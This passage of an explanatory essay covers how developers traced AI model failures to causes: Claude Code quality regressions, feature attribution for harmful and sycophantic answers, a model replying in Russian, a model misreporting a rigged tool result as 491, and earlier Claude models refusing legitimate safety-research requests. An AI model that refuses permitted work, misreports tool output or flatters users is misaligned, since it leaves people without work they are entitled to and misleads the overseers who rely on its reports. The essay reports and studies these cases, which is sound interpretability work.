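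Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to a similar investigation in spring 2026. In an independent error analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching it (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and explains that the company's checks missed each one for a different reason.

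The first change reduced the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic's tests had shown that this made answers slightly less capable and waits much shorter, and the company judged the result good enough. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change. The company had misjudged how much the decline in capability would matter to them.

The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps and became repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and engineers needed over a week to find it. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This result is promising for automated debugging,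 but it covers only one known bug and doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

The third change was an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline in quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. This test works like painting over the scanner tag, but it removes part of a prompt instead of part of an image.

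### Tracing unwanted answers to features

OpenAI has also looked for causes inside its models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started with single answers. They took prompts to which a model sometimes gave an unwanted answer and sometimes an acceptable one, and asked which features of a sparse autoencoder accounted for the difference. For feature i at token t of the prompt, they calculated

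δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the model's activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The score is high if the feature is more active than usual and makes that answer more likely. The researchers averaged each answer's scores over the prompt, subtracted the acceptable answer's average from the unwanted answer's, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They then strengthened or weakened each of the 100 highest-scoring features and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

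They tried this on two models. One gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on inaccurate health information (35 pairs), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have (148 pairs). The same feature ranked first for both. It was associated with dramatic and extreme language, and strengthening it in a sound model increased harmful answers by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent.

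The scores identified more features that could change the behaviour than a simple comparison of activations in the faulty and sound models did. But strengthening a feature shows only that it can produce a behaviour. Weakening it in the faulty model is a better test of whether it normally does, and for many of the high-scoring features this reduced the unwanted answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not identify the training examples responsible or report a repair to a released model. The first model also resembles one with a planted fault more than a product that failed in use.

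### From a Russian answer to faulty training data

In a 2026 case, investigating a single odd answer led to a probable bug in the data. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a message from someone who was awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka. The first question was why the model had replied in Russian.

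Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated a model that replied in Russian to a prompt containing the word "vodka". They used a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that is rewarded in training for closely reconstructing the activation from the description. The descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began to use it.

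The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. They do not report retraining the model without them, which would have tested whether the mismatched examples caused the behaviour. A program that compared the languages of each prompt and its response could also have found these examples, but only after someone thought to check for a mismatch.

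The descriptions are more useful for suggesting such a check than for proving a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often, as were statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens.

Ai2 describes another case, in which training its open Olmo models on people's preferences between answers made them more capable but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of this change to the training data.

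### When the first explanation was wrong

In another test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. In the model's system card, a February 2026 report on its testing, Anthropic writes that the investigators suspected the model of lying on purpose because features related to deception were active.

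An attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that result influenced its answer more than the tool's output did. Features related to deception became active after the model had written the wrong report, and Anthropic infers that the model recognised the discrepancy only then. A developer who looked only at which features were active, and not at when or what they affected, could have tried to fix the wrong fault. The system card does not describe a fix.

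Anthropic did measure an improvement in a third case. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that earlier Claude models refused legitimate requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and built a test for it. The refusal rate on this test fell from around 60 per cent for the earlier models to 14 per cent for Opus 4.6. Features associated with harmful requests were active while Opus 4.6 read one of the prompts that it still refused, which suggests that it misclassified the request rather than inventing an excuse afterwards. But Anthropic does not say which change in training reduced the refusals, and the analysis cannot show that looking at the features led to the improvement, because it concerns a refusal that remained in the new model.
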